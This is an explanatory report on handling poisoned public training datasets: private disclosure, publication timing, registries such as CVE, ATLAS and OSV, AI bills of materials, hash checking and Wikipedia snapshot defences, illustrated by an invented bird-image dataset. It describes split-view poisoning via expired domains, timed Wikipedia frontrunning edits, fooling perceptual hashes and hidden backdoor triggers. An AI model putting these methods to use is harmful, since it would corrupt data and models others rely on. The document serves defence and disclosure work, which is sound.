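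The person reporting a poisoned dataset can guess at its suspected effect, as long as they label it as a guess. Telling the maintainer that nobody has tested the effect is more useful than making a confident claim they can't support.

People tend to leave out the information in the last row. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know whether a finder had already gone public or was about to, because this affects how fast they have to move. Only CERT/CC's form and one of Google's asked about it, so the finder should volunteer it.

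Unlawful images need separate treatment because even sending the evidence may be a crime. Only one of the 12 reporting systems, the AI Incident Database, had guidance on child sexual abuse material. Child-safety experts in the consultation wanted this evidence sent to organizations such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Anyone who finds such images should ask one of these organizations what is safe to tell the maintainer, and shouldn't attach anything.

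### Where to send it

The obvious way to report a dataset on Hugging Face, the "Report the repository" button, is not confidential. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, it opens a public discussion in which the person gives a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue. Reports about datasets appear in the community tab, according to Hugging Face's *Reports on the Hub*, so anyone can read the record numbers a finder includes.

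Someone who finds a poisoned dataset on Hugging Face can report it privately to security@huggingface.co, the address the company gave for security concerns in its July 2026 notice about the break-in. Hugging Face hasn't said whether the people who read that inbox handle poisoned training data, but they should at least know who does. A public flag on the dataset's community tab becomes useful later, because people who use the dataset may look there.

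Common Crawl's *Privacy Policy* lists the email address info@commoncrawl.org and a contact form. The *Contact Us* page also directs people to a discussion group and a mailing list, but these are meant for the wider community and are unsuitable for confidential reports. Common Crawl keeps a public page of known faults in its data and invites people to report more through the contact page.

Removing material from Common Crawl's archive may take a long time. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* describes how an organisation asked in July 2024 for its members' content to be removed. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that about half of it was gone. The request concerned ordinary publishers' content, and Common Crawl may treat a security problem more urgently. Still, a finder can't count on the poison being gone within a few weeks.

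Anyone can undo a bad edit on a live Wikipedia page, and should do so immediately so that the next dump doesn't include it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, is responsible for the dumps. Carlini's team took its findings to researchers there and also contacted the maintainers of the LAION datasets.

### How the maintainers of ten datasets responded

Carlini and colleagues made the best-documented disclosure for public datasets, although nobody was known to have exploited the weakness they reported. They contacted the maintainers of all ten image datasets in their original study and suggested adding a SHA-256 hash of every picture.

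FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes. Of the other eight datasets, six added them: CC3M, its larger successor CC12M, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION-5B. The paper's main table still lists these six as having no hashes. COYO-700M still had only perceptual hashes, which an attacker can fool, and VGG Face had none.

Six out of eight is a good result, but it reflects decisions by only two organisations. LAION maintains four of the six datasets, and Google, where several of the researchers worked, made the other two. A finder who doesn't know the maintainer may have less success.

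Hashes also need software that checks them. Most people downloading the large image lists used a free tool called img2dataset, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. The researchers added a hash-checking option to it. This was probably the most useful thing they did after finding the problem, since one change to a popular tool can reach more people than letters to every maintainer. The option helps only people who turn it on and whose list contains hashes, although the researchers say it stops the attack for anyone using the tool.

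The Wikipedia half of the disclosure led to less action. The team told Wikimedia's researchers about frontrunning and later suggested two defences. One was to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker couldn't predict when a page would be copied. English Wikipedia's editors take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If the copying were spread evenly over 24 hours, bad edits made at the start would survive only in articles copied in the first 2.5 hours, so the team estimated that this would protect 89.5% of articles. More bad edits would survive if an attacker kept restoring them from new accounts. The other defence was to delay each snapshot and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it.

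Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out, but the paper doesn't report that Wikimedia adopted either defence.

The clearest failure was that three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no cryptographic hashes. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC each had between 276 million and 375 million images, and between 0.09% and 0.24% of their data was already on expired domains. Their makers could have read the paper's warning, but nobody could have privately notified them as maintainers before the datasets existed. Preventing this would take a change in the tools or in what hosts require of new uploads.

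The list of six datasets is also out of date as a guide to what people can safely download now. Three of them were parts of LAION-5B, and Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that LAION-5B was retracted after child sexual abuse material was found in it. Anyone relying on this protection should check that their copy of a dataset's image list includes hashes and that their downloader is set to verify them.

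### Two procedures designed for AI

Cattell and colleagues propose Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a version of coordinated disclosure for AI models. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's "defined intent and scope". The company that supplies the model, the vendor, has to set out this intent and scope in a model card, a public description of the model's purpose and known faults. A vendor might write, for instance, that its image generator makes pictures that are safe for children.

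The finder submits example inputs and the outputs that the model shouldn't have produced. The vendor checks that the examples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour is within the model card's scope and violates its intent. It can reject the report or ask for more data if the examples look unrepresentative. A finder who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the vendor's confidential data before deciding. Without an appeal, the vendor of a closed model could deny the problem, because it is often the only party able to verify it.

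Longpre and colleagues describe a trial of this process on models at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference. Participants received detailed model cards and filed reports with statistical evidence, and a panel was available to settle disputes. The same steps could work fairly well for a dataset with an active maintainer. The maintainer would take the vendor's role, and a description of what the dataset is supposed to contain would replace the model card. In the bird example, the description "photographs that match their captions" would be enough for the sparrows to count as a flaw.

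If a dataset has no maintainer, the procedure stalls almost immediately, because nobody can accept or reject the report and the panel only hears appeals against rejections. Counting 30 days of silence as a rejection would let the panel hear the case. But the panel can't edit anyone's files, so a host would have to agree in advance to act on its findings.

The panel would also have less to do. Anyone can download a public dataset and check its records, so the facts are rarely secret. The panel would still have to make judgements, for example about whether a strange group of records is an attack or a badly made website. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that datasets are a gap in their proposal, because the field has no good equivalent of the tools that track which components a program uses.

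Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same fault, so a finder may have to fill in a separate form for each company. Their system, FLARE-AI, which builds partly on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, lets a finder fill in one form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. The finder can then choose recipients from dozens of developers, coordinators and incident databases, or download the report and send it directly.

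This works better when the maintainer is missing, because the report doesn't depend on one person answering. It is still awkward for datasets, because the form asks which AI system is affected and the software suggests recipients based on the model named there. The suggestions would help a finder who knows which models used Garden Birds, but a finder who knows only the dataset would have to pick the recipients by hand, and perhaps none of them could fix the list.

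Longpre and colleagues count data poisoning among the problems their reports can describe in the standard terms used for software vulnerabilities, but they leave flaws that spread through shared training data to future work. They have not yet measured whether the system speeds up fixes. The evidence so far comes mostly from sessions in which security researchers tried early versions and pointed out confusing questions.

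Today, sending one report about an abandoned dataset to several recipients seems more promising than a formal appeal, because it needs no new institution. Someone still has to make sure the host is one of the recipients.

### When to publish

Software researchers who find a flaw often give the company 90 days before they publish it. Cattell and colleagues mention the Google researchers who got ChatGPT to leak training data by asking it to repeat one word forever. The Google researchers told OpenAI privately and went public after 90 days. The delay made sense in that case because OpenAI ran the model and could change it for everyone at once.

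A corrected version of a poisoned dataset protects new downloaders, but the maintainer can't fix the copies people already have. Those people will keep the old version until they hear that something is wrong. Most of them will only hear through a public notice, so publishing one is part of the repair.

Delaying disclosure gives more people time to download the poisoned data. Carlini and colleagues counted at least 29 downloads of CC3M and ten of LAION-400M per month. At those rates, a 90-day delay in disclosing a poisoned version would mean at least 87 more copies of CC3M or 30 of LAION-400M. The counts are several years old, but they were probably underestimates.

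Publishing details of a poisoned dataset can also help attackers. A list of bad records shows other attackers which websites to target and what kind of material got past the filters. If the list includes the trigger, anyone who reads it can set off the backdoor in models already trained on the data, but the people running those models need the trigger to test them.

Publishing hashes of the poisoned records, without their contents, lets users find and delete the matching records in their own copies. However, an attacker can also download the public dataset, hash every record and read the matches. Publishing record numbers has the same problem. Taking down the official copy first makes this a little harder, but mirrors will usually remain. A finder who publishes a usable list should assume that it reveals the trigger, and should tell the developers of affected models beforehand.

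How long to wait depends mostly on whether anyone is being harmed in the meantime:

- If new downloads are still fetching poison, the finder should publish a short warning within days. It only needs to name the dataset, the affected versions and the dates, and tell people to stop downloading. The list of records can follow once the maintainer has removed the entries and developers have had time to check their models.
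- If the problem is a weakness that nobody appears to have used, as in the Carlini disclosure, it is reasonable to wait up to 90 days for a fix. Early publication would mainly help attackers.
- If the maintainer has gone, a long wait gains nothing from that side. The host and the model developers still need some notice, but two or three weeks should usually do.

These periods are suggestions, since the 90-day custom comes from software and datasets have no settled equivalent. The finder should propose a calendar date in the first message. "When the data is clean" is a bad deadline because an archive may take six months to remove only half of the poisoned data. The finder can fairly move the date earlier if someone else publishes first or if new evidence shows that the attack is still going on.

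### Whether the law requires a report

No general law appears to require a private person to report a poisoned public dataset. The two European laws people usually mention have other aims. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU AI Act on reporting incidents involving high-risk AI systems, and say that the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to set up coordinated disclosure. They describe similar requirements for operators of critical infrastructure in the EU and for civilian agencies and federal IT contractors in the United States.

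As described, these duties fall on organisations that make or run systems. They don't obviously cover a researcher who finds 412 altered bird pictures, or a volunteer who maintains the list. If poisoned data led a high-risk system to cause serious harm, the company that made or ran it might have to report what the system did, even if nobody had to report the dataset.

Longpre and colleagues' paper is about reporting forms and gives each law only a line or two, so it is a starting point and doesn't replace legal advice. A company that sells products in the EU should check which duties apply to it and when they take effect. A report through FLARE-AI may not satisfy a regulator, because the system doesn't format submissions for regulators.

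Finders worry that a maintainer or company might sue them. Some organisations publish a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who investigate in good faith and follow the stated rules. It helps to look for one before sending the report, and to keep a record of whom the finder told and when.

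## Recording poisoned datasets in public registries

A private report reaches only the people the finder contacts, so everyone else with a copy of the dataset has to learn of the problem another way. Software users can check a public registry, a searchable list with an entry for each known problem. No existing registry works well for poisoned datasets, although several cover related problems and researchers have proposed new registries.

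### What an entry has to do

A registry entry should let someone who has never heard of the attack learn that a dataset is affected, identify the poisoned versions, and check their own copy. Software registries can do this with little more than a product name and version number, because everyone who installs version 2.4 of a program gets the same files.

A version number isn't enough to identify poisoned copies of an index dataset, which lists the addresses of files rather than containing them. For example, everyone who uses version 1.2 of Garden Birds, an invented dataset, has the same list, but whether they got pictures of hawks or sparrows depends on when they downloaded them. The registry entry therefore needs the same dates, addresses and hashes as the finder's report.

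Stored copies of a dataset are easier to record. Everyone who downloads a given Wikipedia dump gets the same file, so its date and hash are enough to identify it. Hugging Face keeps datasets in Git, which gives every revision of the files its own identifier, so a registry entry could name the exact revisions that contain the poisoned data.

A hash of the whole file only helps people who have an unaltered copy. Someone who took a random tenth of a text dataset with 250 poisoned documents probably has about 25 of them, but the hash of their smaller file won't match the original's. Hashes of the individual documents would still match, as long as nobody has cleaned up the text since. The entry therefore has to state exactly what was hashed, such as the raw text before any cleaning.

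Some entries will be wrong because many alerts are false. Dataset maintainers need a way to dispute entries. The registry should mark a mistaken entry as withdrawn instead of deleting it, so that people who acted on it can learn that it was wrong.

### What existing registries hold

Since 1999, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) has given publicly known software vulnerabilities standard identifiers that vendors and scanning tools all use. According to Klein and Nygate (2026), in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, a post for the security company Palo Alto Networks, CVE leaves out harmful artefacts such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. Searching CVE for a dataset's name will at best find flaws in programs that handle the dataset.

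MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. Its entries describe types of attack, and four of them concern poisoned data:

- MITRE's *Poison Training Data* (AML.T0020) covers changing data or its labels so that models trained on it have a hidden weakness.
- *Publish Poisoned Datasets* (AML.T0019) covers releasing such data to the public, as the first section described.
- MITRE's *Data* (AML.T0010.002) covers reaching a victim through data it relies on. This includes ordinary malware as well as poison, so the number alone doesn't tell a reader which of the two they are dealing with.
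- MITRE's *Erode Dataset Integrity* (AML.T0059) covers spoiling a dataset to make it less useful or trusted, and to waste the time of people who have to correct it. Pictures that artists alter with Nightshade would probably fit here.

These numbers come from D3FEND, another MITRE site, which reproduces ATLAS definitions and may lag behind them. *Data poisoning*, a page by the security vendor Vectra AI, lists published poisoned datasets, models and tools under a different number, AML.T0115. MITRE (2026) now releases ATLAS monthly, and the official data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), had reached release 2026.07. Anyone citing a technique should give its name, its number and the date they looked it up.

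MITRE also grades the maturity of each technique in ATLAS. It lists publishing poisoned datasets as "demonstrated", which is below "realized", the grade for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. The lower grade is consistent with the lack of confirmed cases.

The catalogue's case studies are more specific, but they aren't warnings about particular data. PromptRiskDB's *Web-Scale Data Poisoning*, a copy of ATLAS case study AML.CS0025, describes the split-view research by Carlini and colleagues on ten datasets and labels it an exercise. A hurried reader could conclude that those datasets are poisoned, but the researchers only showed that someone could poison them.

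An older ATLAS case study is closer to a real poisoned dataset. It concerns VirusTotal, a service that security companies use to share suspicious files. In 2020, somebody used a tool that rewrites program code to make many variants of one ransomware sample, then submitted them to VirusTotal. Security products classified the variants as the same ransomware family, even though some of them wouldn't run. The submissions tampered with a shared source of data, but not with a dataset that people download under a name and version. The case study is meant to teach defenders about the attack and isn't designed for checking a local copy of the data.

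Two other collections are the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which records weaknesses in AI systems, and the AI Incident Database, which records harm or near-harm, mostly from news reports. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) compared nine such collections in *Position*. In a version of the paper with counts from June 2025, AVID had 53 entries and the AI Incident Database had more than 1,000, most of them unrelated to security. Only three of the nine collections took direct submissions, and only one used anonymous reports.

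The comparison's examples are a malicious software dependency, some malware detectors that attackers evaded, and a case of search engine poisoning. The comparison mentions no entry for a specific poisoned training dataset in any of the nine. If one exists, it may not help much with checking files, since news stories and research papers rarely list the hashes of bad records.

The best working model is the public list of malicious software packages kept by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. These packages are pieces of shared code that somebody published or altered to attack whoever installs them. Each entry is a small file in a standard format that gives an identifier, the package's name, where it was published and which versions are bad. Scanners read the list automatically and compare it with the packages a project uses. Nobody has to decide whether a package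 has a "vulnerability", because the advice is to remove it.

The list is for packages, so it doesn't cover poisoned datasets. But its format, called OSV, can already describe a range of revisions in a Git repository, so it could record a poisoned dataset on Hugging Face without changes. Getting tools to use the entry would be harder, because scanners look at a project's list of software dependencies, which seldom includes datasets.

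### The dispute over CVE

Klein and Nygate want CVE, or something closely tied to it, to cover poisoned datasets. They describe the programme as a central warning system and argue that its exclusion of harmful artefacts creates "security blind spots". They favour CVE mainly because companies already have staff and software that act on its entries, so building on it would be the quickest way to get a new standard accepted. The post doesn't explain who would assign the numbers or what a dataset's entry would contain.

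NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE is the wrong tool. Under CVE policy, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA thinks most problems people want to record against models are either flaws in the surrounding software or properties all models share. It puts poisoned datasets in a separate group, along with tampered model weights, and says supply chain security mechanisms should track them.

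The post proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get a CVE:

- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee?
- Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help people find and fix it?

NVIDIA expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost every case, because recording that a model could be poisoned would only repeat what everyone knows about machine learning. It allows one possible exception, for a model that somebody deliberately backdoored through its training data, since those weights are a specific file that people can track. Even then, NVIDIA thinks that checking where data came from and whether it is authentic will often work better.

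The second question is a good test, and a poisoned dataset passes it fairly easily. People would learn something new about a specific set of files from an entry for Garden Birds 1.2, and they could act on it by deleting 412 pictures. NVIDIA's complaint about entries that only restate a general weakness therefore doesn't apply. Its remaining arguments are that a dataset may not count as a product with a weakness under the definition, and that supply chain mechanisms work better.

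Provenance and authenticity checks, like a matching hash, can't show that a file was clean when the maintainer published it. They also don't alert someone who downloaded the data two years ago. For that, people need a registry that lists known bad versions.

CVE also separates mistakes from malice less clearly than the two posts suggest. In 2024, a backdoor found in official releases of xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, received the identifier CVE-2024-3094 even though someone had planted it deliberately. A poisoned version of an otherwise sound dataset looks fairly similar, although a dataset is not software.

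Both companies have money at stake. Palo Alto Networks sells AI security products, and customers who had to track poisoned datasets would have another reason to buy them. NVIDIA publishes AI models and would have to deal with any CVEs assigned to them. These financial stakes are a reason to look closely at both companies' arguments, but they don't make either argument wrong.

There is little sign that CVE will change its scope soon. Its public forum on AI in July 2026 was about using AI to find software vulnerabilities, and the summary from the CVE Program (2026) doesn't mention poisoned datasets. The summary also reports no clear consensus on the scope of broader changes to the programme. A meeting summary doesn't set policy, so a decision could still come from elsewhere.

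The timing is also bad. Some participants said vulnerability reports had risen at least tenfold, and many described backlogs. An official from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it was getting harder to work out who should assign CVE numbers for abandoned projects. Old datasets would add many more abandoned projects. Klein and Nygate are right about the gap, but a separate list modeled on OpenSSF's looks like a quicker way to fill it than waiting for CVE.

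### Proposals for something new

Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) proposed a central repository in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* after finding that withdrawn datasets often stayed in circulation. The repository would archive datasets and track changes and withdrawals, and research publishers could check papers against it. Under the framework, maintainers who withdraw a dataset would also explain the risks and the timetable and offer a way to appeal.

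The proposal would help people learn that something is wrong with a dataset, and it would reach researchers when they want to publish and have a reason to care. But it is mainly about withdrawing datasets, often for ethical or legal reasons. A maintainer who removes 412 bad entries from a list of two million has no reason to withdraw the rest, and users need to know which 412 they were.

Carlini and colleagues modelled their public log on the logs of website certificates. It would hold every address, caption and image hash, so downloaders could check the list they received against the public one.

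Over time, outsiders could also use the log to spot expired domains and wrong captions. The log can't identify poison, though, so it would be most useful alongside a registry, whose records could cite particular log entries and describe what is wrong with them.

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a new database of AI vulnerabilities with a standard record. Organisations would assign identifiers, much as they do for CVE. Each record would have 15 fields, including the affected model, the root cause, the severity, the affected products, the mitigation and the current status.

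None of the 15 fields is for a dataset's version or hash. Whoever recorded the Garden Birds attack would have to put the dataset's name in the root cause or description field, as free text that a program can't reliably match. The record is also designed for an affected model that has a vendor. If 50 companies trained models on the pictures, somebody would have to write 50 records or find all 50 companies first. The paper's worked example is a privacy attack on two cloud services, so it doesn't test how the format handles poisoned data.

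Fazelnia and colleagues point out that the usual system for scoring the severity of software vulnerabilities fits AI badly, because the same weakness can be trivial in one product and catastrophic in another. The problem is worse for datasets, because the person writing the entry may not know of any model trained on the data. A dataset registry would do better to describe the evidence and leave out a severity score.

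Bieringer and colleagues call the attempt to adapt the existing systems "doomed to fail", for several reasons. Security staff already know that nearly any model can be attacked, so they learn little from a list of weaknesses. They need to know which attacks have actually happened. A weakness may have no patch. It can be impossible to prove what caused a model's behaviour, since finding a poisoned example doesn't prove that the model learned from it. And companies keep their models and data secret, so outsiders can't reproduce the problem.

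Those are serious problems for a registry of attacks on models, but the worst of them don't apply to public datasets. Anyone can inspect the data. An entry can record that somebody replaced 412 pictures without making any claim about a model, and a user can delete the pictures without waiting for a patch. A registry limited to public datasets would be much easier to run than the one Bieringer and colleagues have in mind.

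Their recommendations also apply well to poisoned datasets. They want exact identifiers for reused data and models, machine-readable reports, and an independent body to receive and verify those reports. They are wary of leaving this to a national government, citing April 2025, when US funding for CVE nearly ran out, but they don't say who would fund the independent body. Two of their employers have an interest in the question: Palo Alto Networks and the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AI Incident Database.

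They also suggest that organisations collect harmful examples and release them in batches, to save work and give everyone time to prepare. Batching makes sense for prompts that break a chatbot's rules, but it suits poisoned datasets less well because people would keep downloading the data until the next batch was released.

The US government plans to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), through which organisations would warn each other about threats to AI. The White House recommended it in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, mainly for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Klein and Nygate still described it as something to be established in January 2026, though it may have opened since. Existing centres of this kind mostly share information among their members. If the new one works the same way, it may help a large company that trained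 on a poisoned dataset, but non-members, such as a student with a copy on a laptop, will need a public list.

### Matching an entry to one's own systems

A registry entry for a poisoned dataset is little use to a company that doesn't know which datasets it trained on. Companies often can't work this out afterwards, because the person who downloaded the data has left or the folder has an uninformative name like "birds_final". They have to record where the data came from when they obtain it.

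One way to keep this record is a bill of materials, a list of the parts that went into a product. Software companies already use them to find which of their programs contain a faulty component. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. MITRE's three measures against published poisoned datasets are AI bills of materials, records of where datasets came from, and file verification.

Fazelnia and colleagues wrote that no standard for AI bills of materials existed, but two common formats could already record datasets. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added a dataset profile in version 3.0. It can hold a dataset's version, download location and hash, and its "trainedOn" link connects a model to its training data. CycloneDX, from the software security group OWASP, lets a model's entry list its datasets, each with a version and hashes. The data section that Fazelnia and colleagues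 propose has fields for details such as source, size and collection method, but none for a version or a hash.

A good bill of materials makes the search quick. The company looks for the dataset's name and version in its files, compares the hash, and follows the links to every model trained on the dataset. But the hash is optional in both formats, so the company may not be able to tell from a valid bill whether it has the poisoned files.

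For an index dataset, the hash in the bill is likely to be that of the list, which is the same for everyone. The company should also record when it downloaded the content and keep a hash of each item as it arrived, because people often shrink pictures as they download them, which changes the hash. The tool img2dataset can store these original hashes next to the pictures.

A bill of materials can omit a dataset that a company used only as part of another dataset. Suppose a company trains on a collection called Raptors, which somebody made from parts of Garden Birds. If the company's bill lists only Raptors, a search for Garden Birds finds nothing. A complete bill would also list Garden Birds, but the company can include it only if whoever made Raptors recorded the source.

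People outside the company have less information about what a model was trained on. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. The European Commission's template asks providers to name each large public dataset they used, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of all the public data they used of the same kind, such as text or images. For material they collected from the web themselves, most providers must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content.

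A finder may be able to use the summary to identify which companies to warn about a problem in a very large dataset. It works poorly for small datasets, which could go unnamed even if they contain enough poisoned data to plant a backdoor. The summary is meant to give an overview, so it can't replace the versions, hashes and download dates a company needs internally. An outsider can use it to decide whom to ask, but not to establish that a model learned from the poisoned records.

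### A sample record

The record below continues the Garden Birds example. Everything in it is invented, including the identifier and the registry it would belong to.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | PD-2026-0007 |
| Status | Published 17 June 2026; revised 1 July 2026; nobody has disputed it |
| Dataset | Garden Birds 2M, with the maintainer's name and the official address |
| Form | Index dataset |
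| Affected versions | 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with the hash of each list |
| Corrected version | 1.3, which leaves out the affected domain |
| Affected records | 412, all on one domain; record numbers and addresses attached |
| Download dates | Up to 14 February 2026: original pictures. From 9 March to 2 June: probably replacements. Any other date: check the files |
| Hashes | SHA-256 of each original and each replacement, as the website sent them |
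| Type of problem | Split-view poisoning; in ATLAS, "Poison Training Data" (AML.T0020, looked up on 16 June 2026) |
| Evidence | Change: the finder and the maintainer both confirmed it. Intent: likely, because every replacement has the same yellow square. Effect on models: nobody has tested it |
| Suspected trigger | A yellow square in one corner |
| Known copies | One university mirror; one smaller dataset, Raptors, which uses 190 of the entries |
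| Advice | Stop downloading versions 1.0 to 1.2; remove any replacements from existing copies; tell anyone who trained a model on them |
| Contact | Addresses of the maintainer and the registry, for corrections |
| History | 17 June: warning with versions and dates. 1 July: records, hashes and suspected trigger added, after two weeks' notice to known model developers |

The finder's report listed only version 1.2. The record adds 1.0 and 1.1 because the maintainer found the same domain in the older lists. A split-view attack affects every version that points to the domain, including those published years before the attacker bought it.

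The evidence field lists three claims separately because they usually become clear at different times. The registry can publish the first as soon as two people have seen the change. If the yellow squares turned out to be a bird club's logo, the registry would only have to correct the second claim, and users would still be right to remove pictures of sparrows labelled as hawks.

Suppose a laboratory finds Garden Birds 1.2 in its bill of materials, with a download date of 1 March. That is between the last sighting of the originals and the first sighting of the replacements, so the date doesn't show which pictures the laboratory downloaded. The laboratory looks up the hashes it stored for the 412 addresses. It can keep the pictures that match the originals but has to remove any that match the replacements. Any that match neither may be harmless re-encoded copies or a third set from the attacker,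 so somebody has to look at them.

A laboratory that trained on Raptors might never search the registry for Garden Birds, but it would find this record by searching for Raptors, because the record lists known copies by name. It could also search its own data for the 412 addresses. If it kept neither addresses nor hashes, it could still check its hawk pictures for sparrows.

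## Repairing, reissuing or withdrawing the dataset

The quickest repair is to delete the bad records. The maintainer of the invented Garden Birds dataset might need an afternoon to leave 412 entries out of the next version, and new users would no longer get the sparrows. But somebody could buy another lapsed domain on the list, and people who already have version 1.2 would go on using it.

The maintainer can also publish hashes so that downloaders reject changed content, issue a new version, or withdraw the dataset. Most repairs need more than one of these.

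| Measure | What it fixes | What it costs or breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the bad records | New downloads no longer include the records somebody found | Misses the ones nobody found; leaves the dataset open to the same attack |
| Publish hashes of the content | Downloaders can reject later changes, including attacks nobody has noticed | Rejects harmless changes too; fails if the hashes are of poisoned content |
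| Issue a new version | People can say exactly which data they used | Old versions stay in use, and new results aren't strictly comparable with old ones |
| Withdraw the dataset | The official copy stops spreading | Stops legitimate work, and nobody new can check earlier research |

### Deleting records

A maintainer should release a corrected file under a new version number, with a short list of changes. If the maintainer keeps the old number, two researchers could report results on "Garden Birds 1.2" without knowing that they had used different data.

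On Hugging Face, uploading a corrected file leaves the old one in the project's history. A script that specifies an earlier revision will keep fetching the poisoned file unless the maintainer also erases that history.

Any deletion makes earlier research harder to repeat. Removing 412 of two million pictures, or about 0.02%, is unlikely to change an ordinary accuracy score, but researchers can't use version 1.3 to exactly repeat an experiment run on version 1.2. People investigating the attack have a stronger need for the old data, because they may want to train a model on it to see the attack's effect. The maintainer can keep a private copy for them and publish its hash. If the images are unlawful, however, the maintainer has to delete every copy.

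Reproducibility is a weaker argument against repairing index datasets than it seems, because the content at the listed URLs changes anyway. In CC3M, ordinary changes to websites have harmed reproducibility far more than any repair would.

### Checking hashes

Hash checking completely stops a split-view attack if the maintainer's hashes come from unpoisoned images and the downloader's software checks each download against them. The software has to hash the bytes as they arrive, before any resizing.

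In the CC3M test by Carlini and colleagues, strict checking kept only the 1.1 million images that still matched in 2023, which is a third of the original 3.3 million, or 38% of the 2.9 million still online. The check rejected 1.8 million images that were still online, while the other 0.4 million were already missing.

In 2022, expired domains that an attacker could buy hosted 1.04% of CC3M, or about 34,000 images. A maintainer could remove every entry whose domain has lapsed or changed hands and probably lose a few per cent of the dataset at most, compared with 55% under strict checking. This protects less than strict checking because it doesn't catch an attacker who breaks into a website, and the maintainer has to repeat it because domains keep lapsing.

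Checking domains is probably better for a small research dataset with an active maintainer. A company that starts from a list of billions of entries can more easily tolerate discarding every mismatch.

Perceptual hashes are a compromise. A typical one shrinks the picture to a small grey version and records its coarse pattern of light and dark as a short code. Resizing or recompressing the picture changes few digits of the code, so the software accepts any picture whose code is close enough to the original's. It would probably accept many of CC3M's 1.8 million changed images, though Carlini and colleagues give no count.

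Many different pictures have similar perceptual hashes, so an attacker can adjust the pixels of a poisoned picture little by little until its hash is close to the original's. This gradual method doesn't work against a cryptographic hash, because every small change produces an unrelated hash. Perceptual hashes are still useful for deciding which changed pictures a person should look at first.

Adding hashes after the pictures have changed can make things worse. Suppose the Garden Birds maintainer downloads all the pictures again in June and hashes them. The list now records the substituted sparrow pictures as correct, so the software will reject an original hawk picture that somebody recovers from an old copy.

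A hash check can't detect changes made before the hashes were computed. Nobody saved the original LAION-400M files, so the dataset's hashes presumably come from a later download, after many of its images had already changed. Maintainers should publish the date they computed the hashes, so that users know which changes the check can't detect.

Hashes also give no protection if nobody checks them, as often happens with PubFig and FaceScrub, which have no official download program. PubFig had no hashes until version 1.2. A maintainer who adds hashes should also supply software that checks them by default and reports how many pictures it rejected from each domain. A domain where every picture fails is worth investigating, although the website may only have re-encoded its whole library.

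### Repairing snapshots

Hashes don't help against frontrunning, so the publisher has to change how it takes the snapshot. Carlini's team suggested two defences to Wikimedia, random order and a delay.

If articles are copied in random order, the attacker's best plan is to make the edit as copying starts. If editors take Δ hours to undo it and copying takes T hours, the edit gets into the snapshot only if the article is copied in the first Δ hours. The chance of that is Δ/T, so the protected share is 1 − Δ/T. With Δ = 2.5 and T = 24, the protected share is 89.58% (89.5% in the paper).

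English Wikipedia would mainly need to copy its articles in random order, since copying already takes nearly a day. A small Wikipedia would also have to copy more slowly. If copying took three hours and review still took 2.5 hours, random order would protect only 17% of the articles.

The 89.5% is probably too high, because the formula treats every bad edit as lasting 2.5 hours. In the team's data, 32% of reversions took more than an hour and about 10% took more than a day. An edit that lasts more than a day gets into a 24-hour snapshot whatever order the pages are saved in, so the protected share can't be much above 90%, even before counting edits that last several hours.

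The attack's estimated success rate was only 6.5%, lower than the roughly 10% of bad edits that this defence lets through, because the team counted every doubtful case against the attacker. A rougher estimate from the same data is that an attacker can time an edit to within about an hour of the copying, and 32% of bad edits last that long. By that estimate, nearly a third of well-timed edits would get into the dataset today.

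The other defence is to copy the articles, hold the copy for a day, and apply corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Corrections from everyone else must wait for the next snapshot, or an attacker could use the delay to delete good text. About half of reversions happen within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes cuts the surviving vandalism from 50% to 10%, the fivefold reduction claimed in the paper. Compared with edits that have already stood for an hour, the reduction is closer to threefold.

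A one-day delay matters little for a dump that comes out twice a month, and it looks like the better of the two defences. Neither would stop every attack, since an attacker can make subtle edits or choose articles that get little attention and languages with few moderators.

It is unclear whether Wikimedia has adopted either change. In the NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), security agencies from four countries still described Wikipedia's snapshots as happening "at known times", but they cite the 2023 research and may not have checked again. Outsiders could find out by analyzing the edit times in a recent dump, which is how Carlini's team worked out that several parallel jobs were copying articles in order of their ID numbers.

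Users can hold a Wikimedia dump for a few days and then remove the edits that volunteers have since reverted. They don't have to wait for Wikimedia to do this, but each user has to do it separately.

### The government guidance of May 2025

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* with CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They released it on 22 May 2025, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

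Much of the agencies' advice on public datasets repeats the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed. The agencies also advise maintainers to download the content again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed, and users to take only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.

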